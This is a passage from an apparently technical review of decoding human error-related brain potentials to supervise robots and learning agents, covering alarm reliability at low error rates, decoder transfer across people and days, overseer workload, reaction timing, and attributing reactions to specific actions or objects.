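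These systems are hard to rank because the review summarises each by its average accuracy, which can be high even for a poor decoder when errors are rare. The review also left out papers that only developed decoders, so its range of accuracies shows what people achieved in applications, which may be below what the best decoders can do.

One experiment outside the review achieved high accuracy for every participant. Kim and Kirchner (2023), in *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, fitted eight people with a powered brace that bent and straightened the arm along with them. The brace briefly pushed the opposite way in 20 percent of movements, and the computer recorded when. Participants felt this error on their own arm, unlike an overseer who watches a robot from a distance. They also pressed a button when they noticed it, so the decoder could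 have picked up brain activity from the press. Extra recordings without a press gave similarly high accuracy, but they came from only two people.

### What an alarm is worth

The decoder's alarms are less likely to be right when errors are rare. Suppose it runs on 1,000 trials with the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the robot-arm experiment. If errors occur in 30 percent of trials, as they did in the experiment, it flags 210 of the 300 errors and about 92 of the 700 correct trials, so 69 percent of its alarms are right. If errors occur in 1 percent of trials, it flags 7 of the 10 errors and about 131 of the 990 correct trials, so only 5 percent of its alarms are right.

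The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds of an error after an alarm = odds before × TPR / (1 − TNR),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Here the last factor is 0.70 / 0.132, or about 5.3. An alarm always multiplies the odds by 5.3, whether they start at 3 to 7 or at 1 to 99.

A supervisor who watches a robot all day sees it continuously rather than in two-second trials. If the detector raised four false alarms a minute and the robot made one error every ten minutes, there would be about 40 false alarms for each error, and fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be correct.

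These figures assume that the two rates carry over from a robot that often errs to one that rarely does. *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* provides some evidence that they might. Its devices moved at random at first and made fewer errors as they learned. Decoding accuracy averaged 72.5 to 74.3 percent in the three experiments and did not change significantly as errors became rarer. But overall accuracy can stay level while the true positive rate falls, because errors make up a shrinking share of the trials.

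The true positive rate could also rise, since rare errors are more surprising and surprise enlarges the later part of the response. That would help little. Even if the decoder caught every error, only 7 percent of its alarms would be right at a base rate of 1 percent, because nearly all of them would come from correct trials. A stricter threshold would raise that percentage more, but it would also miss more errors.

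### Combining readings

Another remedy is to take several readings of the same event. Several overseers could watch the robot, or one overseer could watch it repeat a movement. If the mistakes in the readings are independent, each additional alarm multiplies the odds by another 5.3. The table shows this calculation for the rates from the robot-arm experiment.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Errors caught | Correct trials flagged | Share of alarms that are right, with 1% errors |
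|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 70% | 13.2% | 5% |
| Both of two readings | 49% | 1.7% | 22% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 4.8% | 14% |
| At least three of five | 84% | 1.9% | 31% |
| All three of three | 34% | 0.2% | 60% |

Majority rules improve both rates at once. Unanimous rules make the alarms more trustworthy but miss more errors.

Successive windows of one recording do not give independent readings. In the robot-arm experiment, two neighbouring windows shared 432 of their 450 ms, so a burst of noise that caused a wrong reading in one would probably cause a wrong reading in the next. Requiring the same reading in two consecutive windows therefore filters out only the briefest mistakes.

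Windows further apart can help if the signal lasts long enough. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) decoded the movements people imagined in order to choose a robot's actions. Accuracy was 70 percent in offline tests and 86 percent in live use. The paper attributes the higher live accuracy to the sliding window, which reduced the effect of single wrong readings, and to a feature that let users cancel a wrong reading by looking away. People can keep imagining a movement for several seconds, while an ErrP is over in about one second.

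Using several people does not guarantee independence either. If two supervisors hear the colleague shout, both may react, and their recordings will agree even though the arm did nothing wrong. Suppose that 1 percent of correct movements startle everyone who sees them, perhaps because the arm jerks. Combining more readings will not stop the program from flagging those movements. If 1 percent of all movements are real errors, at most about half of the flagged movements can be real errors.

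### New users and new days

Average rates also hide large differences between people. In *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface*, nine people used a system that reads which flickering target a person is looking at. For the eight people whose system made mistakes, the share of mistakes that the ErrP decoder caught ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 69 percent. The system hardly ever erred for the person with 0 percent, so that figure is weak evidence about their brain.

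Some of the variation comes from how people watch. In the pointing-robot experiment, balanced accuracy ranged from 80 to 97 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that some participants judged the robot as soon as its arm began to move, while others waited for the finger to point. The best time windows for training differed from person to person, but the researchers used the same windows for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

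Researchers usually train a separate decoder for each person. According to the review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, this takes 20 to 30 minutes of deliberately staged errors. Even then, there may be few examples to train on. *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* had only 22 error trials per participant, and the researchers picked each person's time window by looking at the average response.

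A decoder trained on other people would save that time but is usually less accurate. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024), in *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, tested both kinds of decoder on seven people playing a computer game in which the snake they steered went the wrong way in 20 percent of turns. With gel electrodes, balanced accuracy was 82.3 percent for personal decoders and 72.6 percent for decoders trained on the other players. With dry electrodes, which are quicker to put on, it was 78.8 and 71.2 percent. The researchers also trained a decoder entirely on simulated brain signals, which reached 71.0 percent with gel electrodes and 62.7 percent with dry ones.

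Their paper also describes work by Schonleitner and colleagues on adapting a general decoder to a new user. Personal decoders reached a balanced accuracy of 88.3 percent and the general one 72.7 percent. Updating the general decoder with correctly labelled trials from the new user raised its accuracy to 84.3 percent. When the decoder labelled the new trials itself, accuracy fell to 68.5 percent because it trained on its own labelling errors. The self-labelling decoder tended to improve only for people whose signals it already decoded well.

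The robot-arm experiment is an exception. A decoder trained on 14 participants and tested on the remaining one had a true positive rate of 72.6 percent and a true negative rate of 87.9 percent, about the same as the personal decoders. Compared with a personal decoder, it did worse for some people with above-average results and better for some with below-average results. The error was the same abrupt stop and lift for everyone, which may have made the responses more alike. A shared decoder may work less well for people whose bodies or brains differ from those in the training data. Müller-Putz and colleagues report that the responses of eight people with spinal cord injuries varied more in shape than those of eight people without such injuries.

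A decoder can also stop working well for the person it was trained on. Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG*, tested 25 stroke patients on two days about a month apart. The participants attempted hand and foot movements and then saw a tick or a cross. They believed this feedback came from their brain signals, but it was random. The researchers used equal numbers of error and correct trials, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

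| Decoder | Trained and tested on the same day | Trained on one day, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, whole epoch | about 90% | about 63% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | about 69% | about 68% |

The network's advantage disappeared after a month, so a lot of what it had learned applied only to the first day. The linear decoder was less accurate at first but barely got worse. People's same-day accuracies on the two days were uncorrelated, so accuracy in one session is weak evidence about accuracy in the next, at least for this group. The researchers conclude that such decoders need training data from the same day.

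### The state of the overseer

Accuracy can also change within a session as the overseer becomes busy, bored or confused. John and colleagues studied mental workload in 24 people who moved an industrial robot arm towards targets on a screen. As they moved it, they solved arithmetic problems ranging from single digits to three-digit subtraction, and the answers indicated which target came next. In a third of trials, an invisible obstacle stopped the arm and the screen went black.

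Both the early negativity and the later positivity in the brain's response to the stop shrank from easy to medium sums, and again from medium to hard ones. Participants also chose the right target less often and moved the arm more slowly as the sums got harder. Difficulty changed from trial to trial, so tiredness over the session cannot explain the effect. A supervisor who has to plan the next job while watching the arm might also produce weaker signals when the arm fails.

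The researchers then trained EEGNet to predict the size of the response from the two seconds of EEG before the obstacle. They report close predictions and propose using them to warn that a person may not notice an error. But they pooled trials from all participants, so the network may have partly learned to recognise people with large or small responses, and it is unclear whether it would work for a new person.

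Boredom may have a similar effect. In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots*, Fuji and Natsume (2024) had people guide a robot through a large maze. The robot ignored their choice of direction at 30 percent of junctions. Some participants said they became bored, and in the second half of the task the ErrP was smaller and a neural network decoded it less accurately. The experiment did not separate boredom from tiredness or from getting used to the robot's errors.

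Published accuracies may not reflect such losses because experimenters try to avoid them. In the snake game study, the researchers excluded a participant who had slept badly and felt extremely tired and unfocused. The exclusion makes sense when comparing decoders, but a tired night-shift supervisor is one of the people whose missed reactions would matter most.

In the stop-button case, the supervisor sees an arm working normally and hears what she takes for a warning. Liu, Yin and colleagues studied a simpler version of this conflict in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026). Twelve people watched an agent move through a maze and pressed a button when it went against an arrow on the screen. In some blocks, a tone, a vibration or both also indicated whether the move was right. In others, the experimenters reversed these signals, so that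 a correct move came with the tone for a wrong one.

The decoder, a variant of EEGNet that used a single electrode, had these average accuracies:

| What accompanied the picture | Signals agreed | Signals conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.7% | – |
| Tone | 88.1% | 82.1% |
| Vibration | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Tone and vibration | 91.2% | 86.5% (both reversed) |

All three drops were statistically significant. When both signals were present and only the vibration conflicted, the drop was 1.6 percentage points and was not significant. Even with conflicting signals, accuracy was no lower than with the picture alone.

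That last comparison is doubtful because of how the researchers cut the epochs. They centred error epochs on the button press, but correct moves had no press, so they centred those epochs on the agent's arrival at the junction, when the tone or vibration also came. The decoder could therefore have told the two apart partly by the brain activity behind the press, or by the response to the tone or vibration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the press, though the scalp pattern did not look like that of a hand movement. The comparison between agreeing and conflicting signals is safer, because both conditions had the same kinds of epoch.

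Other evidence on conflict is mixed. Kim and Kirchner describe an experiment by Tessadori and colleagues in which people watched a moving cursor while wearing a vibrating band on each wrist. Vibration improved decoding, and it made no difference whether it came from the correct side or the opposite one. Conflict may matter more when the second signal indicates whether the move was right, as the tones in the maze did, than when it only gives a direction.

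### Misses that repetition cannot fix

A true positive rate of 70 percent can arise in two ways. The decoder might have a 70 percent chance of catching any given error, or it might catch every error while the overseer is paying attention and none during the 30 percent of the time when she is not. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if an experiment reports only the average, but the two have very different consequences.

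Suppose the robot arm makes the same mistake five times. If the decoder misses each one independently with probability 0.3, the chance that it misses all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. But if the supervisor always looks away during that part of the job, her brain does not respond to any of the five. The decoder may still flag some of them by chance, but no more often than it flags correct movements. More repetitions would not fix this, so a learning program would go on treating the mistake as acceptable.

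False alarms can be systematic as well. If an overseer flinches whenever the arm moves fast, the decoder will keep marking fast movements as errors, even when they are correct. A better decoder would make this worse because it would detect this real reaction more reliably.

Finding systematic misses requires information beyond the decoder's output. An eye tracker could show whether the supervisor was looking at the arm, although people can look at something without following it. The workload predictions of John and colleagues might identify stretches when she was too busy to react, if they work for new people. Occasionally staging a harmless error would test her attention and the decoder together. If the decoder stopped detecting the staged errors, the program could disregard the absence of error signals around that time instead of counting it as approval.

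## When the overseer reacted

Even a correct alarm comes after the reaction it detects, and the reaction comes after whatever provoked it. Suppose the robot arm swerves at 10.00 seconds. The supervisor might recognise the error at 10.25, a decoder might report her reaction at 10.38, and her hand might start to move at 10.42. An intervention log records when she presses the button, which is later still if she has to reach for it. A learning program needs the time the swerve began, because the swerve is the movement it should learn to avoid.

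Two sums relate these times:

decoder's report = start of error + time to recognise it + time to decode the reaction

hand movement = start of error + time to recognise it + time to decide and move

EEG and hand responses to an error are both delayed by the time the overseer takes to recognise it. A decoder can detect the reaction before the hand responds if decoding takes less time than deciding and moving, but it cannot remove the delay before recognition. An EEG record therefore estimates roughly when the overseer recognised the error, and researchers have to work back from there to when the error began.

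Omedes, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Decoding of Error Potentials During the Monitoring of a Reaching Task*, show how much recognition times can vary. Three people watched a ball travel towards one of eight targets on a screen. In half the trials it set off towards the wrong target, and in 30 percent of the others it swerved partway. Participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed an error. Their average reaction times ranged from 345 to 426 ms after a swerve and from 567 to 878 ms after a wrong start. Reactions to wrong starts were also two to three times as variable, perhaps because participants didn't know when the ball would set off, whereas seeing it move kept them alert for a swerve.

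The researchers then sorted individual trials by how late the person pressed. After a wrong start, the voltage rose at about 350 ms regardless of when the person pressed, but the dip and rise that followed shifted with the press. Omedes and colleagues attribute the early rise to seeing the ball move and the later waves to judging the movement. An EEG record can therefore contain traces of both, and the estimate of when the person reacted depends on which one the decoder has learned to recognise.

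### A lead of about 40 milliseconds

In *EEG-based Error Detection can Challenge Human Reaction Time*, Wimmer, Weidinger and colleagues compared how quickly a decoder detected errors from EEG with how quickly people reacted by hand. Nineteen people sat in a real but stationary glider, wearing a virtual reality headset and 63 electrodes, and steered a virtual glider through a series of rings. Before 30 percent of the rings, one of three errors suddenly occurred: the ring jumped sideways, the glider rotated while the person was flying straight, or the glider rotated while the person was steering. Each person experienced 63 errors of each kind over nine runs of almost five minutes each.

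Participants could choose whether to correct the errors. Ten did so, on 78 percent of occasions, and nine did not try. For those ten, the researchers compared when the control stick began to move with when sliding-window detection first raised an alarm. They tested personal decoders and generic ones trained on the other 18 participants. All times are averages in milliseconds from the start of the error.

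| Error | Hand moved | Personal decoder | Lead over hand | Generic decoder | Lead over hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring jumped | 414 | 375 | 39 | 368 | 46 |
| Glider rotated in straight flight | 427 | 384 | 43 | 361 | 66 |
| Glider rotated during steering | 419 | 385 | 34 | 345 | 74 |

The decoders were significantly faster than the hand in every case. But a robot might choose a new action every 50 ms, and the personal decoders' lead of 34 to 43 ms is shorter than one step. Depending on where the step boundaries fall, the alarm would come one step before the hand movement 68 to 86 percent of the time and in the same step otherwise. This is a small gain for a learning program that has to decide which action was wrong.

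An intervention log would be empty for the nine people who let the errors pass, but the EEG averages, which included all 19 participants, showed a clear response to each kind of error. A decoder could therefore supply the times of reactions that the log doesn't record. The researchers tested their decoders only on the ten people who made corrections, so how well this would work for the other nine is unknown.

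### How the scoring affects the lead

The size of the lead depends partly on how Wimmer and colleagues counted detections. They counted an error as detected only if all alarms in that trial came between 100 and 600 ms after the error began, and they calculated detection times from those trials alone. A late alarm therefore lowered a decoder's measured accuracy but did not increase its measured detection time.

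Alarms scattered at random over that period would occur at 350 ms on average and would appear to precede the hand movement by 64 to 77 ms. The researchers counted hand movements between 200 and 700 ms, a window with a midpoint of 450 ms. If the alarms and the hand movements were both randomly timed within their windows, the decoder would still appear to lead by 100 ms.

The generic decoder for rotations during steering was the fastest, averaging 345 ms, but also the least accurate. It detected only 52.0 percent of errors and raised false alarms in 40.6 percent of correct trials, so some of its early detections were probably chance alarms. A looser alarm rule may also have made it faster. It needed a probability above 0.5 in two consecutive windows, whereas the researchers tuned the rule for the personal decoders, which could require as many as six. Each extra window adds 16 ms.

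Chance matters less for the personal decoders. They raised false alarms in 6 to 15 percent of correct trials, each 1.5 seconds long. About a third of those alarms would fall within any given half-second, so chance might produce hits in 2 to 5 percent of error trials. The decoders detected 66 to 85 percent of errors, and these chance hits would lower the average detection time by about 3 ms at most.

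Filtering is a bigger concern for live use. Wimmer and colleagues filtered the recordings afterwards, using later samples too, which avoids the delay that a live filter adds. A delay of 40 ms would cancel most or all of the personal decoders' lead. These decoders also tended to raise alarms just before 400 ms, when the training window ended, so a different window might have given a different lead.

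Detection times can also be too short because decoders miss slow reactions. In the experiment with the ball, people took 357 ms on average to press the button for swerves the decoder detected and 515 ms for those it missed. Based on the reported percentages, it missed only about three swerves in the test data, so this is weak evidence. Reactions to missed wrong starts were also slower, but by less (704 ms against 620 ms). Omedes and colleagues point out that they trained the decoder on epochs aligned to the start of the error, in which a late reaction may not yet appear.

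### Braking before the pedal moves

The decoder can save more time when the movement is slow. A driver who sees the car ahead brake has to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving* (2011), Haufe, Treder and colleagues measured what brain signals could add. Eighteen people in a simulator drove 20 metres behind a car at 100 km/h. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car braked hard, and they had to brake at once to avoid a crash. According to Science News, most took about 700 ms.

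The researchers recorded EEG, muscle activity in the right leg and the positions of both pedals. At a given level of accuracy, emergency braking could be detected earliest from EEG, then from muscle activity, then from the pedals. A simulated assistance system that used EEG and muscle activity detected emergency braking about 130 ms earlier than one that used only the pedals, which would shorten the stopping distance at 100 km/h by 3.66 metres.

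Later papers sometimes describe this result differently. *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* reports that the system detected braking 130 ms before the driver braked. But Haufe explained in *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011) that the figure compares a detection system that uses brain and muscle sensors with one that doesn't, averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. It does not measure the time between a brain signal and the foot's movement. It also includes the contribution of the leg muscles, although Haufe credited the early detection mainly to EEG.

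Haufe, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving*, repeated the experiment in a real car on a closed test track. The gain was similar, and it persisted when drivers had to listen to speech imitating a passenger. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, report that 20 people took part. In both studies, adding the brain and muscle signals improved detection between about 200 and 1,000 ms after the brake lights came on.

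The EEG pattern in these studies combined a visual response to the brake lights, a P3 and a readiness potential (a slow negative shift before a voluntary movement), so it was not simply an error-related potential. An overseer who only watches may not prepare any movement, in which case a decoder trained on drivers would lack part of its signal. Blankertz and colleagues warn that a driver who has begun preparing to brake may still decide to avoid the obstacle another way, so an early alarm could signal an action that the driver then abandons.

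Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, report that their system detected the intention to brake about 600 ms before the braking itself, with 91 percent accuracy, in a study of ten people. This lead is measured back from the driver's own braking, so it is not comparable with Haufe's 130 ms. If a driver brakes 700 ms after an emergency begins, an alarm 600 ms before the braking would come only 100 ms into the emergency. The brain is still registering the event at that point, so the alarm would be better evidence that something had happened on the road than that the driver had decided to brake.

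### When the start is hard to see

Jumping rings and flashing brake lights have an obvious beginning. In the glider experiment, even a small change in circumstances delayed the brain's response. The late positive peak came 345 ms after a rotation in straight flight but 390 ms after the same rotation during steering, when the person's own movements made it harder to notice.

Wimmer and colleagues compare this delay with one in Lopes-Dias and colleagues' 2018 joystick experiment, in which people sometimes lost control of the cursor. In half the trials the cursor jittered from side to side, which masked the moment when control was lost. The response to masked errors was smaller and came 28 ms later on average, and at the best-performing thresholds the decoder also detected these errors later. People may have taken much longer to notice some masked errors than others, which would make the averaged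 response both later and flatter.

A separate decoder, trained to tell masked errors from unmasked ones, did no better than chance. A program that dates errors by subtracting a standard delay from every alarm would need some sign that a reaction was late, and the shape of the response did not provide one in this experiment.

Many robot errors develop gradually. An arm may drift slowly off its path, and the supervisor has to watch for a while before she is sure anything is wrong. Omedes and colleagues studied such errors in *Analysis and asynchronous detection of gradually unfolding errors during monitoring tasks* (2015), in which eight people watched a device that sometimes left its correct path suddenly and sometimes gradually. Sudden errors produced the usual response. When the researchers aligned the recordings to the start of the gradual errors, the average showed no recognisable pattern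 at the scalp, and they could not train a decoder on those errors.

A missing average does not mean that the brain failed to respond. If recognition times are spread out, the peaks from some trials coincide with the dips from others and cancel. For a rhythm of *f* cycles per second and normally distributed recognition times with a standard deviation of σ seconds, the share of the wave that survives averaging is

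e^(−2π²f²σ²).

At 4 cycles per second, a timing spread of 20 ms leaves 88 percent of the wave, and a spread of 100 ms leaves 4 percent. The spread for a slow drift could easily be larger than 100 ms. Even after wrong starts of the ball, which were abrupt, the timing of each person's button presses had a standard deviation of 220 to 388 ms.

Omedes and colleagues worked around the problem by training a decoder on the sudden errors, whose start they knew, and sliding it over the recordings of gradual ones. They took each detection as an estimate of when the person had recognised the error, and aligned the recordings to the detections instead of to the start of the drift. Averaging the recordings now revealed a response, which seemed to come from brain areas involved in processing errors.

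The method is partly circular. The decoder picks out stretches of recording that resemble the response to a sudden error, so their average will resemble it too, even if some of the alarms are false. Aligning and averaging the decoder's false alarms on correct movements in the same way would show how much of the pattern is due to this selection. The estimated times are also times of recognition, so they don't show how long the device had been drifting before anyone noticed.

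In continuous tracking, even the time of recognition is hard to define. *Continuous error processing during a closed-loop 2D tracking task* (Pulferer and Müller-Putz, 2022) analysed 30 recorded sessions of a task in which the feedback was sometimes wrong. EEG differed significantly between correct and wrong feedback, but hardly at all between two kinds of wrong feedback. A follow-up, *Getting off track* (Pulferer, Kostoglou and Müller-Putz, 2023), links activity in the brain's feedback-processing network to the continuing mismatch between target and feedback. Such a signal can show that something is wrong during a stretch of movement, but the time assigned to the reaction depends on how large a signal the researcher chooses to count as one.

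### Sharp dates and ranges

An EEG record can show fairly precisely when an abrupt, visible error occurred if the overseer was watching for it. The brain responds after a roughly constant delay, which researchers can measure with staged errors and subtract. Skin and blood signals develop over seconds, so they could not time an event as precisely. But the EEG delay depends on the kind of error. The late positive peak came at 315 ms when the ring jumped and at 390 ms when the glider rotated during steering, so using the wrong delay could shift the estimate by 75 ms, more than one 50 ms control step. Timing an error to within a few tenths of a second is more realistic than identifying the exact step.

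For a gradual error, the same record gives only a range of possible start times. Suppose the robot arm drifts off its path at 1 centimetre per second, and the supervisor notices when it is between 2 and 5 centimetres off. If she recognises the error at 12 seconds, the drift began between 7 and 10 seconds. That range covers 60 control steps, and a decoder that detects her reaction 40 ms before her hand responds does not narrow it.

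Knowing how large an error must be before she notices it would help more. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, report that the brain response reflects both the size of the error and the person's ability to perceive it. It might therefore be possible to estimate each overseer's threshold, though it can change. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2025), in *Brain computer interface training fosters perceptual skills to detect errors*, gave people live feedback on their ErrPs during five days of practice. These people became better at noticing small errors, while those who practised without the brain feedback did not. If an overseer improved in this way, a range based on her earlier threshold would reach too far back.

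The shout in the stop-button case began abruptly, but the supervisor had to make out the words and interpret them as a warning. If an EEG decoder placed her reaction at 13.7 seconds, half a second before the button press, and the detection was correct, whatever she reacted to must have begun before 13.7 seconds. How much earlier it began depends on how quickly she understood the shout, and a delay measured with jumping rings would be a poor estimate of that time.

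## What the overseer reacted to

The supervisor reacted at 13.7 seconds, but several things could have triggered the reaction. The arm had just made a series of small movements, a colleague had shouted, and the blue crate was in view. "Locating" a reaction can mean finding the part of the brain that produced it, the step of the agent's behaviour that it followed, or the object or event that set it off. A learning program needs the step, and often the object too.

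### The source in the brain

Researchers can estimate where in the brain a response arose by working backwards from its pattern across the scalp. They usually place error responses in the anterior cingulate cortex, even when a brain-controlled device makes the mistake, according to *Errare machinale est*. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) had people watch a cursor move around a grid and traced the response mainly to the same region.

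Because so many kinds of error activate this area, activity there does not show which error occurred. A dropped part and a swerve could both produce it. Activity in other areas may hint at the kind of error. For example, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that the posterior parietal cortex is involved in the response when a target jumps while someone is reaching for it. But that activity would not show which of several targets had jumped, or when.

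### Which action

In most experiments, researchers know which step the overseer reacted to because the computer controls when each event happens. Zander's cursor, for example, moved only once every three seconds. But a working robot may choose several actions a second without pausing for anyone to react.

The simplest solution is to subtract a typical delay. If reactions usually come 400 ms after the action, the program blames whatever the robot was doing 400 ms earlier. But delays vary, so Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, spread the feedback over several recent actions. Their method, TAMER, learns from a trainer who presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. It starts from a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the key press. An action that began *b* seconds before the press and ended *a* seconds before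 it receives the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from *a* to *b*.

An action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. The program predicts the feedback from a mixture of the recent actions, weighted by their credits. If the prediction is wrong, it corrects its estimate for each action in proportion to that action's credit.

In one of Knox and Stone's tests, people trained a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car took a new action about every 150 ms, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be any value between 200 and 600 ms. The table shows the resulting credits for a key press that comes just as an action ends. For comparison, it includes an EEG alarm with an average delay of 375 ms, as for the jumping rings in the glider experiment, and an assumed standard deviation of 50 ms.

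| When the action took place | Credit from a key press | Credit from an EEG alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms before the signal | 0% | 0% |
| 150–300 ms before | 25% | 7% |
| 300–450 ms before | 37.5% | 87% |
| 450–600 ms before | 37.5% | 7% |

The two earliest candidates receive equal credit for the key press, so it can't separate them. The EEG alarm points to one action because its delay varies less. But if the alarm comes 75 ms later, halfway through the next action, the boundary between two actions falls exactly 375 ms before the alarm, and each action receives 50 percent of the credit.

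More feedback can break such a tie if the two actions sometimes occur separately, because the harmless one will also appear in stretches that the overseer approves of. But if the arm always tilts its gripper and opens it 50 ms later, only the delay before the overseer's reaction can show which action the overseer objects to. Averaging many reactions reduces the random variation in that delay, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about its typical length. If that assumption could be off by 75 ms, as in the glider experiment, no number of repetitions could show whether the overseer objected to the tilt or the opening.

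An agent can learn without assigning credit perfectly. Nineteen people trained the simulated car, and on average it did better in its first few attempts than programs that learned without a trainer. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that the best shape for the density is still unclear and that researchers often spread credit evenly. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used a gamma distribution, an uneven curve that Knox and Stone had also suggested.

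Brain signals need their own probability density for delays. Knox and Stone ruled out delays under 200 ms because people cannot press a key that fast, but the brain response in Zander's experiment peaked at about 180 ms. A program that used this peak to time reactions would have to allow delays under 200 ms.

A more serious problem is that TAMER's credits always add up to 1. This makes sense when a trainer presses a key to grade the agent. But a brain response can have other causes, and TAMER would still divide all the credit among the agent's recent actions. After the shout, all the credit would go to the arm's movements. A program could reserve some credit for outside causes, but the delay alone would not determine how much.

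### Which object

Even if the program finds the right step, the arm may have been near several objects at the time. An eye tracker can narrow the choice by recording where the overseer looked. People look around in jumps, with pauses called fixations in between. A fixation-related potential is the brain's response in an EEG epoch that starts when the eyes land on something. *Toward FRP-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Finke, Essig and colleagues, 2016) explains that this landing provides a time marker even when nothing in the scene flashes or jumps. The eyes move about 120 to 240 times a minute, according to *Brain responses vary in duration*, so there are many such markers.

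In *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking*, Sharma, Martínez Martínez and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with realistic pictures. Thirty-six people searched for a tool in 70 cluttered workshops and for an icon on 70 computer desktops. They looked around freely and clicked on the target when they found it. The researchers tried to distinguish the first fixation on the target from earlier fixations on other things. They used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

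Decoders trained separately for each person were 72.5 percent accurate with EEG alone, 70.8 percent with fixation length alone, and 78.9 percent with both. A decoder trained on other people was more accurate, at 83.6 percent, perhaps because it had more than 6,000 training examples instead of 150 to 200.

As with error alarms, the share of detections that are correct depends on the base rate. If one fixation in 20 falls on the target, and the decoder is right 83.6 percent of the time for both kinds of fixation, only about 21 percent of the fixations it flags will be on the target. The EEG may also have included preparation for the mouse click. And the participants knew what they were looking for, whereas an overseer may not know in advance which object will cause trouble.

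Looking at an object is also different from reacting to it. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) notes that people look at objects to find the next one they need, guide a hand, line things up or check progress, and that a fixation alone does not reveal the mental event behind it.

People can also react to something before they look at it. In *Classification of Eye Fixation Related Potentials for Variable Stimulus Saliency* (Wenzel, Golenia and Blankertz, 2016), 16 people counted targets among similar items. Some targets were recognisable only when a person looked straight at them, while others had a colour that stood out in the corner of the eye. The decoder's score was the chance that it would rank a random target above a random non-target, where 0.5 is guessing. Using EEG alone, it scored 0.67 for the first kind of target, 0.63 for the second and 0.62 when both kinds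 appeared together. For the coloured targets, the EEG carried information even before the eyes landed on them. If the supervisor is looking at the crate when she notices, in the corner of her eye, that the arm has swerved, her reaction will begin during a fixation on the crate.

### Overlapping responses

The eyes usually move on before the brain has finished responding to what they saw. *Refixation behavior in naturalistic viewing* gives the interval between eye movements as 200 to 300 ms, while Wenzel and colleagues used epochs of 800 ms. The electrodes record the sum of the responses:

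x(t) = Σ r_j(t − t_j) + n(t),

where t_j is the time at which fixation *j* began, r_j is the response to it, and n is the background.

Suppose the supervisor looks at the gripper, at the crate 250 ms later, and at the tray 250 ms after that. A positive wave appears 600 ms after she first looked at the gripper. It could be a slow response to the gripper, or a response to the crate 350 ms after she looked at it. It is less likely to be a response to the tray, which she has been looking at for only 100 ms, unless she had already noticed it out of the corner of her eye.

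Researchers can separate such responses with a form of regression called deconvolution. *(Micro)saccade-related potentials during face recognition* explains that the method relies on natural variation in the time between events. When the gap changes, the two responses overlap differently, so the regression can estimate what each contributes. If the supervisor always looked from the gripper to the crate after exactly 250 ms, the regression could not separate the two responses.

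Deconvolution estimates the average response to each type of event from many examples, so it does not directly show which fixation contained a particular reaction. Similarly, in research on reading, *EEGHyena2* (2026) points out that studies of fixation-related potentials find effects of word properties across groups of people, but that this does not show a decoder can identify those properties from a single fixation.

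Finke and colleagues instead limited what people could see. Their ten participants searched for everyday objects on a screen that was black except for a small circle around the point they were looking at, so they saw only one object at a time. The decoder scored 0.88 on the measure that Wenzel and colleagues used, and 0.78 for people whose data it had not been trained on. The restricted view may partly explain why these results were better than Wenzel's, but an overseer needs to see the whole scene.

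### Sounds and memories

An eye tracker helps little when the trigger is a sound. The supervisor was probably watching the arm when her colleague shouted, so the gaze record would make the arm look like the trigger. A microphone synchronized with the EEG would at least identify the shout as another possible trigger. Researchers could then cut an EEG epoch from the start of the shout and look for a response, although the brain also responds to harmless noises.

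A decoder might learn to recognise that a sound was present. In the maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, tones and vibrations accompanied some of the agent's moves, and the network learned to identify both which of these signals were present and whether the person had perceived an error. The researchers used the signal task only for training and then removed that part of the network, so the finished decoder outputs only "error" or "no error".

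If a memory triggers the reaction, there may be no outside event to record. The supervisor might glance at the tray and remember that the parts in it are the wrong size. *Neural Dynamics of Relational Memory Retrieval Across Eye Movements* analysed fixations by what people were looking at and whether they remembered the item they were being tested on. The eye tracker measured where they looked, but it took the memory test to show whether they remembered the item. Similarly, someone would have to ask the supervisor what she had remembered.

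### A target from many weak readings

Zander and colleagues showed that a computer can find what a person has in mind even if no single reaction identifies it. Nineteen people watched a cursor jump between neighbouring points on a four-by-four grid, with a target marked in one corner. At about 180 ms, the voltage at the front of the scalp varied with the angle between the cursor's movement and the direction to the target. The variation was clearest for small angles, and beyond about 124 degrees, a larger angle made no significant difference.

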